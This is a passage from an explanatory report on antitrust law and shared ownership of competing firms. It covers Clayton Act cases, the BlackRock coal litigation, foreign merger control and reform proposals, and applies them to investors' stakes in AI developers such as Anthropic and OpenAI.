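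Personal and financial ties can also make enforcement look less independent. NDTV reports that Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, and that he gave its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the National Medal of Science while the Justice Department was investigating the company. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, which invested in Groq. Nvidia's board removed Huang in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct. When it reinstated him less than two weeks later, Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

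There is no sign that Trump has interfered in the antitrust investigation, which has continued during his presidency. But the officials running it work for a president who would personally lose money if their findings lowered Nvidia's share price. Sharma mentions suggestions that the American government should buy stakes in leading AI companies. The government would then have a financial conflict of interest too, which is the problem Eucken saw in public ownership.

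## Does antitrust law reach investors who own stakes in several rivals?

American antitrust law began as a response to shared ownership. In 1882 the owners of about 40 oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, led by John D. Rockefeller, in return for certificates that paid them part of the combined profits. The companies remained separate, but the same trustees voted the shares in all of them. Other industries copied the Standard Oil trust, and in 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act to stop such combinations.

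A holding company could also put rivals under common control, as a trust did. In 1901 the banker J.P. Morgan and the railway owner James J. Hill helped set up the Northern Securities Company, which acquired more than nine-tenths of the Northern Pacific railway and more than three-quarters of the Great Northern. The two railways competed for traffic on roughly parallel routes to the Pacific coast. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the combination violated the Sherman Act. The government didn't have to prove that rates had risen, because a single owner had the power to end the competition and no reason to preserve it.

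Bankers had looser influence, through seats on company boards. In 1912 and 1913, a House committee led by Arsène Pujo found that people from Morgan's firm and a few allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies. Brandeis publicised the findings, and in 1914 Congress passed the Clayton Act, which covers shareholdings in Section 7 and shared directors in Section 8. Lawmakers aimed Section 7 mainly at holding companies and secret purchases of competitors' shares, according to the FTC and Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025).

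Antitrust law has therefore long dealt with common ownership. But an investor with 5 percent of each of two competitors lacks the majority control that the Standard Oil trustees and Northern Securities had.

### Du Pont's stake in General Motors

The Supreme Court dealt with a much smaller holding in 1957. The chemical company du Pont had bought 23 percent of General Motors by 1919 and had become its main supplier of paint finishes and fabrics. The government sued in 1949 and won. The Court concluded that du Pont owed its position as supplier partly to its shares, not only to the quality of its products, and later made it give up the stake.

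A stake well short of control can violate Section 7, and the government can sue whenever the stake begins to threaten competition, however long ago the investor bought it.

The du Pont case is the closest precedent for the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owns about as much of OpenAI as du Pont did of General Motors, and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are somewhat smaller. A plaintiff could argue that the investments, rather than better service, won the cloud contracts. But du Pont's shares had votes, and the Court thought those votes gave it more influence because the other shares were spread among many holders. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, which also divides its spending among several clouds, so it would be hard to show that any one investor had shut the others out.

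### What Section 7 prohibits and exempts

Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to anyone who acquires "the whole or any part" of a company's stock where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". A plaintiff doesn't need to prove that the buyer gained control or that prices have already risen. The harm can come from the purchase itself or from how the buyer later uses the shares. The section doesn't exclude non-voting shares, so it also covers Amazon's and Google's stock in Anthropic.

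To qualify for the solely-for-investment exemption, an investor must have bought the shares only as an investment and must not use them, "by voting or otherwise", to substantially lessen competition or attempt to do so. The FTC and Justice Department interpret this to mean that a court can't examine the effect of a purchase made solely for investment, but can examine what the investor did with the shares afterwards.

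Suppose a fund buys 5 percent of each of two AI developers for the financial return, and the shared ownership makes their managers slightly less eager to cut prices. Under the agencies' interpretation, the purchase is exempt. If the fund later presses both developers to delay their next data centres so that computing power stays expensive, it is using its shares to lessen competition and loses the exemption.

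The word "solely" also excludes an investor who wants dividends but has a second, commercial motive. A federal court in Delaware held in 1981 that intending to influence management significantly disqualifies an investor, even one who doesn't intend to control the company. Courts also interpret exemptions from antitrust law narrowly.

Cloud companies would have trouble using the exemption, because an investor that also wants a large cloud contract, as at least one of them did, isn't investing solely for a return. Even without the exemption, a plaintiff would still have to show that the stake was likely to reduce competition substantially.

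### Elhauge and Lambert

Scholars disagree about whether the fund with 5 percent of each developer could break the law without pressing anyone to do anything. Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Horizontal Shareholding* (2016) that it could. He doesn't regard large institutions as passive, because they vote at shareholder meetings and talk to managers. Even for a truly passive investor, he thinks the exemption only raises the standard of proof, from a likely reduction in competition to an actual one. The investor need not have intended harm.

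Elhauge proposed that authorities investigate share purchases that raise the MHHI by more than 200 points in a market where it is above 2,500, and check whether prices rose or were likely to rise. The fund in the earlier example, which owned a fifth of each of four companies, would warrant investigation under this test because its stakes raised the MHHI from 3,000 to about 3,400. Elhauge later argued that the Sherman Act also applies, because the trusts it was meant to stop were common shareholders.

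Lambert reaches the opposite conclusion in *Mere Common Ownership and the Antitrust Laws*. By "mere" common ownership he means minority stakes in competitors, with no illegal agreement and no control. In his view, investors use shares to lessen competition only if they intend to, so they are still exempt if prices rise as a side effect of their holdings. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply either, because it requires an agreement, and managers who each decide separately to please the same shareholder haven't made one.

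Lambert's interpretation of "using" is more natural. Under Elhauge's, an index fund could break the law because of how managers reacted to its holdings, and it might have no way of knowing they had reacted. The history of the trusts doesn't help Elhauge much either, because their trustees had the control that Lambert excludes from his definition. But Elhauge has a good case against venture investors who take board seats, help choose executives and decide whether a start-up gets more money, because they do more than wait for a return.

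### The coal case

No court had ruled on the question when Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. Two more states joined later. The three fund managers owned shares in nine competing coal producers, and their combined stakes in seven of them ranged from 25 to 34 percent. The states alleged that the managers had agreed to make the producers mine less coal in the name of fighting climate change, and had profited from the higher prices. They wrote in the complaint, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024), that producers were obeying "the commands of Larry Fink", BlackRock's chief executive, and his fellow asset managers. The states asked for damages and an order that could make the managers sell shares, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*.

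As evidence of an agreement, the states pointed out that all three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2021, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day. Members promised to work towards net-zero emissions across their investments. BlackRock and State Street also voted against some directors of coal companies because of poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard met with management from at least four of the companies.

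According to the states' figures, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the output of the producers in the case fell by 19.2 percent. In the South Powder River Basin, a coalfield in Wyoming, their output fell by 18.2 percent, while that of privately held competitors rose by 6.1 percent. This difference is the most useful part of the evidence, because both groups could have profited from the same high prices. But the starting year matters, because demand collapsed in 2020 during the pandemic and total output rose between 2020 and 2022.

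In May 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the states. The Justice Department called it the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on common shareholdings, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The agencies rejected the managers' claim that passive minority investors have blanket protection. They mentioned two earlier cases against financial investors. In the 1970s the Justice Department sued a Cleveland bank that held 27 and 14 percent of two competitors, but the court dismissed the claim as moot after one company sold its competing business. In 2007 the FTC challenged two private equity firms that jointly owned half of the pipeline company Magellan and wanted 22.6 percent of its competitor Kinder Morgan. The firms settled by agreeing not to influence Magellan.

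The FTC and Justice Department sought to protect ordinary fund management. Investors can still discuss board size, pay and reporting with companies whose shares they own, and can press a single company to improve its performance. The agencies took no position on when buying shares in competitors would violate Section 7 if the investor never used those shares to reduce competition.

### The August 2025 ruling

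In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the states' case against the fund managers continue. He held that Section 7 covers partial stakes and that investors lose the exemption if they use their shares to reduce competition. He had to assume at that stage that the states' allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether they were.

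Kernodle wrote that, as far as he knew, no court had addressed whether horizontal shareholding can ever violate Section 7. He thought the section's wording meant it could. But he interpreted "using" shares as purposely employing them, which is close to Lambert's view. The managers preferred "actively employ", but he thought they would lose under either definition. Industry groups had warned that the lawsuit endangered index funds. He replied that the states were not attacking "mere common ownership" but the alleged use of shares to cut coal output.

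The claim that the three managers had agreed with one another was weaker, and Kernodle called it "a close call". The states had no direct evidence, such as a recorded conversation, and relied on the managers' similar behaviour and their shared climate and financial motives.

That claim also affects the Section 7 argument. Kernodle compared the managers' combined stakes with du Pont's 23 percent. Hanawalt and Fitch (2026), in *Guilt by (Climate) Association*, note that BlackRock alone owned only 4 to 16 percent of each coal company. If the managers acted independently, adding their stakes together makes less sense. The same would apply to the roughly 95 investors that Anthropic and OpenAI share.

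Hanawalt and Fitch, who work on climate law at Columbia University, think the states' case is weak. They argue that a coal company could meet a net-zero target by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere, so a promise to pursue such a target doesn't require mining less. They also object to the choice of market. The complaint puts the HHI for thermal coal at only 522, far below the level in the concentrated markets that worry most critics of common ownership. The figure for the South Powder River Basin is 2,409, but the alleged climate agreements didn't single out that coalfield, and only three of the nine companies mined there. A case about frontier AI might avoid this weakness, because few developers have the most capable models.

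Hanawalt and Fitch's most important legal point is that when an investor bought shares solely for investment, courts should require evidence of what happened after the purchase. Section 7 normally requires only that a purchase "may" reduce competition, because a merger is much harder to undo than to prevent. But an investor who bought shares solely for investment loses protection only by using them to reduce competition or trying to. Hanawalt and Fitch complain that neither Kernodle nor the agencies clearly distinguished the two standards.

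### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million while denying any wrongdoing (Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Settlement Agreement*, 2026). For five years, it will not nominate directors at companies held by the American funds it manages itself, try to direct their strategy, or threaten to sell their shares to influence them. It must tell each company at the start of a meeting that it doesn't intend to influence strategy or operations. It also agreed to give the states documents and up to three depositions for their case against the other managers.

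Under the settlement, Vanguard keeps all its shares, but by June 2027 it must try to offer investors a choice over how it votes their shares in funds that hold at least half of the American shares it manages. The settlement makes it harder for Vanguard to press competitors to cut output, but does nothing about the possibility that managers compete less because of who owns them. Vanguard's promise to stay silent about strategy could even make that problem slightly worse, because Hemphill and Kahan thought common owners might soften competition through what they leave unsaid.

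### The November 2026 ruling

BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case, and in March they asked Kernodle to reject the claims for damages without holding a trial. MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026) reports the states' reply that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect purchasers, people who bought electricity rather than coal. According to MLex's *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims* (2026), the fund managers argued that too many markets lay between their investments and a household's electricity bill. A higher coal price has to pass through power stations and electricity suppliers before it reaches a household, and other costs change along the way.

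Jarvis (2026) reported on 2 November that the managers had succeeded in narrowing the lawsuit, but that the judge had let Iowa and Nebraska continue their claims on behalf of electricity consumers. Democrats won the attorney general's office in three of the plaintiff states, Texas, Iowa and Kansas, and antitrust observers think this could end the case, according to Koenig (2026), in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*. Iowa's new attorney general could drop one of the two consumer claims that the judge preserved.

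The court has not decided whether common ownership is illegal when the owners neither coordinate nor press companies to compete less, and it may never do so. The states allege an agreement, public promises, votes and meetings, so they could win everything they ask for without a ruling on a fund that simply holds shares in competitors. Such a fund has a good chance of keeping the exemption under Kernodle's interpretation, but his ruling doesn't bind other courts.

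### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or senior officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove any harm. American authorities also apply it to a firm that puts different employees on the two boards. A venture capital firm with partners on the boards of two competing AI start-ups could therefore break the law even if the partners never discussed the companies with each other.

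The law makes exceptions for small overlaps. Two companies may share a director if either one gets less than 2 percent of its total sales from the competing products. This exception is most useful to the largest technology companies. A company with $300 billion in annual sales could sell almost $6 billion worth of AI products and still share a director with an AI developer that sold the same products.

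Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. That November, after OpenAI's directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI. Apple had reportedly planned to take a similar seat but didn't.

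Section 8 doesn't mention board observers, although they hear much of what directors hear. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies can't use observers to get around the law. They also said a director's resignation doesn't automatically end a Section 8 claim. If it did, a company could keep a shared director until somebody sued.

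Amazon has neither a director nor an observer at Anthropic, so Section 8 offers little basis for challenging its stake. It also does not cover information that passes through a supply contract.

### Merger control in Britain

Competition authorities outside the United States have mostly examined AI partnerships as possible mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy without controlling it. It can also review a deal that takes an investor to either of two higher levels, de facto control or a controlling interest, even if the investor already held a lower one.

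In March 2025, after an inquiry of more than a year, the CMA decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It believed Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 with its first investment, of $1 billion, and the deadline for reviewing that investment had long passed. Microsoft then invested much more and played a part in Altman's return, but the CMA didn't think its influence had increased to de facto control. Microsoft's influence had therefore stayed at the same legal level while OpenAI grew from a research laboratory into one of the most important companies in the industry. The CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

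The CMA also looked at Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon in 2024. It found that Google hadn't acquired material influence over Anthropic. It couldn't review Amazon's investment because Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold and the two companies didn't have a large enough combined share of any British market. Anthropic has grown so much since then that it would almost certainly pass the sales test now. A new investment that gave Amazon or Google material influence could be open to review, but buying more non-voting shares might not give them that influence.

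### Germany, Brazil and the European Union

Germany can review a purchase of less than 25 percent of a company if it gives the buyer a competitively significant influence. In 2023 its Federal Cartel Office concluded that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that the office couldn't review the deal because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time. The office said it might look again if Microsoft increased its influence. In 2024 it regarded Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with the start-up Inflection as a merger, but couldn't review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

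Brazil has a clearer rule on minority stakes. If the companies are large enough, a buyer must notify the authority when it acquires 5 percent of a competitor, supplier or customer, or 20 percent of an unrelated company. The authority at least learns of a stake before anyone has to argue about whether it gives the buyer influence. Amazon's and Google's current stakes in Anthropic are both well above 5 percent. The Brazilian authority began examining partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024.

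The European Union's merger rules are narrower because they cover only lasting changes of control. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control of OpenAI. It then asked the companies about their exclusive arrangements, since the rules against anticompetitive agreements apply whether or not anyone has control. The Commission also considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection to be a merger, but the deal was too small to require notification. Seven member states asked the Commission to review it. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that countries can't refer deals that their own laws don't let them review.

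American notification rules have a different gap. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of voting shares, so a company can buy a large non-voting stake in a competitor without notifying the antitrust authorities in advance. Section 7 still applies to the stake, but the authorities have to discover it and decide to investigate. Converting the stake into voting shares can require notification.

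Most of these decisions depended on timing, size or the definition of influence. The authorities never assessed whether the AI developers competed less, so the decisions don't show that the investments were harmless. Merger control works best when one large purchase changes who runs a company. Most of the ownership links in AI came about when an investor bought a small stake in a young company that later became important, and merger control handles such cases badly.

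### How a minority stake helped a cartel

Competitors can use such a link to collude, as a European case outside AI shows. In July 2018 the German food-delivery company Delivery Hero bought 15 percent of its Spanish competitor Glovo. Over the next four years the companies agreed not to hire each other's employees, exchanged confidential information about prices, costs and strategy, and divided up national markets in Europe. Delivery Hero took control of Glovo in July 2022. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the companies €329 million, and both admitted their part in the cartel.

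The Commission said that owning a stake in a competitor isn't illegal in itself. But Delivery Hero's stake in Glovo had given it access to information and a way to influence Glovo's decisions. This was the first time the Commission had punished the anticompetitive use of a minority stake in a competitor.

Delivery Hero's first stake was only slightly larger than Google's in Anthropic. There is no evidence that Google and Anthropic have a similar agreement, and Anthropic's voting rules give Google much less influence than Delivery Hero had. But an agreement not to hire each other's researchers would do more damage in AI than in food delivery, because staff who can move to a competitor are one of the checks on a developer. Authorities in the US and Europe could punish such an agreement under existing law without deciding whether common ownership alone is illegal.

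### Which law applies to which stake

| Ownership pattern | Example | Most relevant law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund owns small stakes in competing developers and stays passive | Index funds, most shared venture investors | Clayton Act, Section 7 | The solely-for-investment exemption probably protects the fund |
| A shared investor presses developers to compete less | No known AI case; the coal lawsuit makes a similar claim | Clayton Act, Section 7 | A plaintiff must prove that the investor used its shares this way |
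| Several shared investors agree to press developers together | No known AI case; the coal lawsuit makes this claim | Sherman Act, Section 1, and Clayton Act, Section 7 | Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement |
| A competitor owns a non-voting stake | Google and Amazon in Anthropic | Clayton Act, Section 7; merger control in countries that review minority stakes | A plaintiff must show likely harm, and the investor has few formal powers |
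| A supplier owns part of its customer | Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI | Clayton Act, Section 7, as in the du Pont case | The supplier may have won the orders on merit |
| Competing companies share a director | Reid Hoffman at Microsoft and OpenAI until 2023 | Clayton Act, Section 8 | Small overlaps are exempt, and the status of observers is uncertain |
| Competitors use a stake to share plans or divide markets | Delivery Hero and Glovo | Sherman Act, Section 1; EU cartel law | Authorities need evidence of the contacts |
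| An investor gains control of a developer | SpaceX and xAI | Merger control; Clayton Act, Section 7 | The buyer may not have been a close competitor |

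## Should the law limit ownership across competing firms, and how?

A fund that owns shares in several competitors but doesn't try to influence them is probably safe under current American law. It is unclear how a court would treat a company's large non-voting stake in a competitor. The best-known proposals for changing the law date from 2016 and 2017, when economists were starting to debate whether shared ownership raises air fares, and they deal mostly with big fund managers. Newer proposals written for AI focus mostly on cloud and chip companies.

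### One company per industry, or 1 percent

The strictest rule comes from Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl (2017), in *A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors*. Each year the FTC and the Justice Department would publish a list of concentrated industries, mainly those with an HHI above 2,500. In a listed industry, a fund manager could own as much as it liked of one company. If it wanted shares in several, it could own no more than 1 percent of the industry, calculated as:

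Share of the industry = Σ βⱼ × sⱼ

Here βⱼ is the fraction of company *j* that the manager owns and sⱼ is that company's market share. Suppose four AI developers have 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent of a market. A manager with 2 percent of each of the two largest developers would own 1.6 percent of the industry, so it would have to sell some shares or move all its money into one developer.

Several small companies can count as one if their combined market share is no more than the HHI divided by 10,000, which is 34 percent in this example. The manager could therefore hold large stakes in both small developers, but not in a large one and a small one.

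Posner and colleagues tested the rule on an imaginary industry with four equal companies. In each company, five large funds own 4 percent each, five small funds own 1 percent each, and the manager owns 1 percent. Shared ownership adds 7,413 points to the HHI of 2,500, which brings the MHHI close to a monopoly's 10,000. If each large fund put all its money into one company, the addition would fall to 125 points. But the calculation assumes that the small shareholders who own the other 74 percent of each company have no influence, so it probably exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of the rule.

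Index funds could be exempt from the limit if they became completely passive. They would have to stop talking to managers and directors, trade only according to fixed public rules, and cast their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. The whole institution would have to do this, so BlackRock couldn't claim the exemption for its index funds while its other funds picked shares.

Posner and colleagues prefer a fixed rule because lawsuits would be unpredictable. In one of their examples, a fund owns 2 percent of each of four equal companies, and each company also has a separate investor with 15 percent. Shared ownership adds only about 130 points to the HHI. Then one of the 15 percent investors runs into financial trouble and sells its shares to many small buyers. The added amount jumps to almost 2,000 points, although the fund hasn't bought or sold anything. If liability depended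 on that figure, the fund could break the law because another investor sold its shares.

### Lawsuits, safe harbours and silent votes

Elhauge (2019), in *How Horizontal Shareholding Harms Our Economy*, still prefers case-by-case enforcement, using his MHHI thresholds only to choose which markets to investigate. He argues that European rules on anticompetitive agreements and joint dominance could also cover shared ownership. As a fallback, he proposes that authorities judge ordinary mergers more strictly in industries where the companies already share owners. This would place no burden on passive funds and would require no new interpretation of how Section 7 applies to them.

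Law professors Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld worry that the threat of lawsuits will scare funds away from supervising companies at all. They propose a safe harbour, a guarantee against prosecution, for an investor that owns 15 percent or less of each company, has no seat on its board and does only what shareholders normally do. That includes voting and meeting managers to discuss pay, succession or long-term plans. The limit looks generous if several investors use it, because five funds with 15 percent each could own three-quarters of every company in an industry and all be protected.

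Rock and Rubinfeld accept that funds could avoid legal risk by voting in proportion to other shareholders, but they dislike the result. If passive funds own 30 percent of a company, an activist investor with 10 percent would have about 14 percent of the votes that decide the outcome. Shareholders who want quick profits might gain influence at the expense of long-term ones. But an activist who owns shares in only one competitor has a strong incentive to want it to compete.

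Another option is to let savers decide how a fund votes the shares it holds for them, as Vanguard agreed to try in its settlement. A 2022 Senate bill, the INDEX Act, would have required this for passive funds whose manager controlled more than 1 percent of a company's votes. Letting savers decide would break up a large block of votes, although many savers would never use theirs.

None of these voting rules would change much at Anthropic or OpenAI, where outside investors don't control the board.

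### Disclosure and the merger form

A milder reform would only make investors report their links to competing companies. The FTC took a similar approach when it rewrote the form that companies file before a large merger. A 2023 draft would have covered people who observe the boards of competing companies, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*. The final version was narrower but still required more information about minority investors and shared directors. All five commissioners, from both parties, voted for it, and it took effect in February 2025.

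The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and a year later Judge Kernodle, who is also hearing the coal case, struck down the form. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains his reasons. The FTC estimated that the average time to complete the form had risen from 37 hours to 105. It couldn't name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped, and it hadn't properly considered cheaper methods, such as asking for more information only when a deal looked suspicious.

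*What's Old Is New Again* (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that an appeals court refused in March 2026 to keep the new form in force during the appeal. The FTC then asked for public comments on a replacement. National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026) reports the Chamber's objection that the agency was treating an illegal form as its starting point. The appeal is on hold until 31 December, and the FTC says it expects to propose a new rule by the end of the year. It has also asked for views on licence-and-hire deals.

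Kernodle's complaint about cost is reasonable, because most mergers are harmless and every filer had to do the extra work. But the FTC would have trouble giving him the example he demanded of a case it had missed if the old form didn't require filers to disclose links between competitors.

Neither form would have revealed Google's and Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic, because the notification law covers only voting shares. A narrower rule would be cheaper and more useful for AI. It could require cloud companies, chip companies and frontier developers to report any voting or non-voting stake of 5 percent or more in a developer, including loans that convert into shares. Only a few dozen companies would ever have to file.

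Companies do arrange deals to stay below reporting limits. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* describes how the device maker Edwards Lifesciences bought a heart-valve developer for $115 million up front, when the reporting limit was $119.5 million. Edwards also promised to invest $25 million in Genesis MedTech, the other party to the deal, which the government said was partly payment for the developer. One day after that deal, Edwards agreed to buy the developer's only American rival at the same stage. In November 2026 Edwards and Genesis agreed to pay $12 million, a record for failing to report a deal, but denied breaking the law.

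### Limits that countries have tried

Japan, the United States and Israel have all limited ownership across companies, though mainly to break up control by families and holding companies.

Before the Second World War, family groups called zaibatsu controlled much of Japanese industry and banking. The largest were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. The American-led occupation dissolved their holding companies and sold the shares widely, often to employees. A 1947 law then banned holding companies and stopped financial companies from owning more than 5 percent of another company. By 1949 individuals owned almost 70 percent of listed shares.

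The old groups partly re-formed after the occupation ended. Parliament raised the limit for financial companies to 10 percent in 1953, and former members of the same zaibatsu bought small stakes in each other, partly to prevent takeovers. No single stake gave control, but together they often made an outside takeover impossible, so limiting each owner did not stop many owners from acting together. Parliament lowered the limit for banks back to 5 percent in 1977 and allowed holding companies again in 1997. The new groups still competed hard with one another, because each usually had its own company in each major industry. Ownership links within a group, such as those between a bank and a steelmaker, therefore did less damage than links between two steelmakers might have done.

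In the United States, eight holding-company groups controlled almost three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business by 1932. Many had several layers of companies and heavy debts, and Samuel Insull's group collapsed that year. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 limited each group to a single connected system, with some exceptions, and removed most of the layers. Anyone with 5 percent of the votes in one utility also needed the regulator's approval to acquire 5 percent in another, a rule similar to a modern limit on common ownership. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

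The Act worked, but it took two decades and a regulator with power over the whole industry. Investors found a way around it. In 2000 Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway bought about three-quarters of the economic interest in the utility MidAmerican but took only about 10 percent of the votes, because a larger voting share would have made it a regulated holding company. Amazon and Google have a similar split between money and votes at Anthropic. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, after critics had argued for years that it kept capital out of the industry.

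Israel's 2013 law restricted pyramids, in which a family controls one company that controls another, and so on. A family that owns half of each company in a chain of three controls the last one with an eighth of the money invested in it. About 20 groups, nearly all family-run, had controlled roughly a quarter of Israel's listed companies. The law banned new pyramids of more than two listed levels and gave existing ones until the end of 2019 to shrink. It also stopped the same owner from controlling both a large financial company and a large non-financial one, and in 2019 the energy company Delek sold control of the insurer Phoenix.

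Most of Israel's large pyramidal business groups disappeared within six years, but several were already struggling with debt, so the law was not the only cause. It is hard to tell whether customers now pay lower prices.

### Splitting AI developers from their suppliers

The most ambitious AI proposals would stop a company from owning both an AI developer and the computing power developers need. In December 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed a framework modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking after the crash of 1929. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the framework would also require federal charters and safety testing. When asked about Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, Jayapal said it would have to give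 up either its cloud business or its AI systems.

Researchers had already suggested similar rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites barring cloud companies from the AI model market as an example of structural separation. Vaithyanathan mentions proposals to ban chip designers from investing in AI developers.

A supplier with no AI model of its own has little reason to give any developer worse service, because it doesn't compete with developers for sales. It could still favour one developer for other reasons, such as a larger order.

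Separation would also break up companies that may work better whole. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains Gemini, and its search profits pay for much of the research. An independent Google DeepMind would have to raise that money from investors and rent its computing power. If it couldn't keep up with its rivals, separation would have removed one of the few frontier developers.

Supporters of utility-style regulation would regulate terms of service as well as ownership. *After the AI Crash* (2026) calls for a Glass-Steagall for AI, utility-style rules for digital companies and a new agency to enforce them. It also proposes turning data centres that lose their customers in a crash into a public cloud. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) sets out a federal law for cloud companies, starting with structural separation. A typical utility rule makes a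 supplier serve all customers on equal terms, which would help a new developer that can't offer a cloud company any shares. But the developer would then depend on the regulator's skill and independence.

A less drastic option would be to review how dependent an AI developer has become on one partner over time. According to Vaithyanathan, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and found that nearly all fell outside merger law. A new test could add up everything a developer gets from one partner, instead of judging one deal at a time.

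Google owns shares in Anthropic, resells its products, and is due to receive about 44 percent of the minimum spending Anthropic has promised the three big cloud providers. An authority could review the whole relationship whenever Google added to it. Vaithyanathan admits that a test broad enough to allow this would also cover a lot of ordinary investment. Europe could instead extend its Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms, to cloud services and AI models.

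Sharma thinks existing American law is enough to unwind the stakes that large technology companies hold in AI developers, and gives a reason for doing so that has little to do with prices. If one developer failed, the losses could spread to the suppliers that hold stakes in it, and then to everyone whose pension holds those suppliers' shares. Selling the stakes to ordinary investors wouldn't remove those losses, but it would keep a developer from losing its main supplier and its main investor in the same crisis.

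Other recent bills do not address ownership. The Miami Herald reports that Senators Grassley and Klobuchar together introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which aims to stop dominant online companies from favouring their own products. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists a 2025 bill on competition in the AI and cloud services that the Defense Department buys. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, which improves the chances of a hearing for Jayapal's plan, but President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

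### One public owner for every developer

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published in June 2026, would do nearly the opposite of limiting shared ownership. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the resulting fund at $7 trillion and says the fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year, but gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

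The fund would own half of every large American AI company. Under the standard formula, each company would put a weight of between 0.5 and almost 1 on its competitors' profits, compared with 1 on its own, depending on how many people shared the other half. A public fund could choose to ignore those profits, since its beneficiaries are also the companies' customers. But if it paid a dividend from its AI shares, voters would have a reason to want AI companies to stay profitable.

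The bigger danger is the control that the shares could give a president. According to Columbia Gorge News, a seven-member commission would vote the shares, and the president would nominate its members for the Senate to confirm. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes the commission's power to block decisions that hurt the public as a main purpose of the bill. A president who won over four commissioners would have a veto inside every leading American developer at once. Norway's state fund, which Sanders cites with approval, owns no more than 10 percent of any listed company.

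Sanders's bill does have one part in common with Jayapal's framework. It would make large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest.

### The attempt to make Google sell

The American government has once tried to make a competitor sell its stake in a frontier AI developer. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies, since chatbots might one day compete with search. At the time Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic and owned about 10 percent of it, according to GZERO Media's *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*.

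Anthropic opposed the forced sale in a February 2025 filing quoted by Mintz (2025), arguing that it would lower the company's market value and make it harder to develop products. Anthropic said its larger rivals would then gain market power, which was the harm the government wanted to prevent. It named OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, as likely to benefit.

In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments (Godoy, 2025, *US drops bid to make Google sell AI investments in antitrust case*). It said the evidence pointed to a risk of unintended consequences for the AI industry, and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments. AI Now Institute's *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds* (2025) criticised the reversal, arguing that search won't become truly competitive without enforcement in the wider AI industry.

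Judge Mehta would probably have refused to order Google to sell its stake in Anthropic anyway. In his September 2025 remedies ruling, he declined to order the sale of Chrome. He wanted a significant causal connection between the asset and the monopoly, and proof that a sale was necessary, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. That connection would have been hard to show for the Anthropic stake, because Google built its search monopoly long before it owned any of Anthropic.

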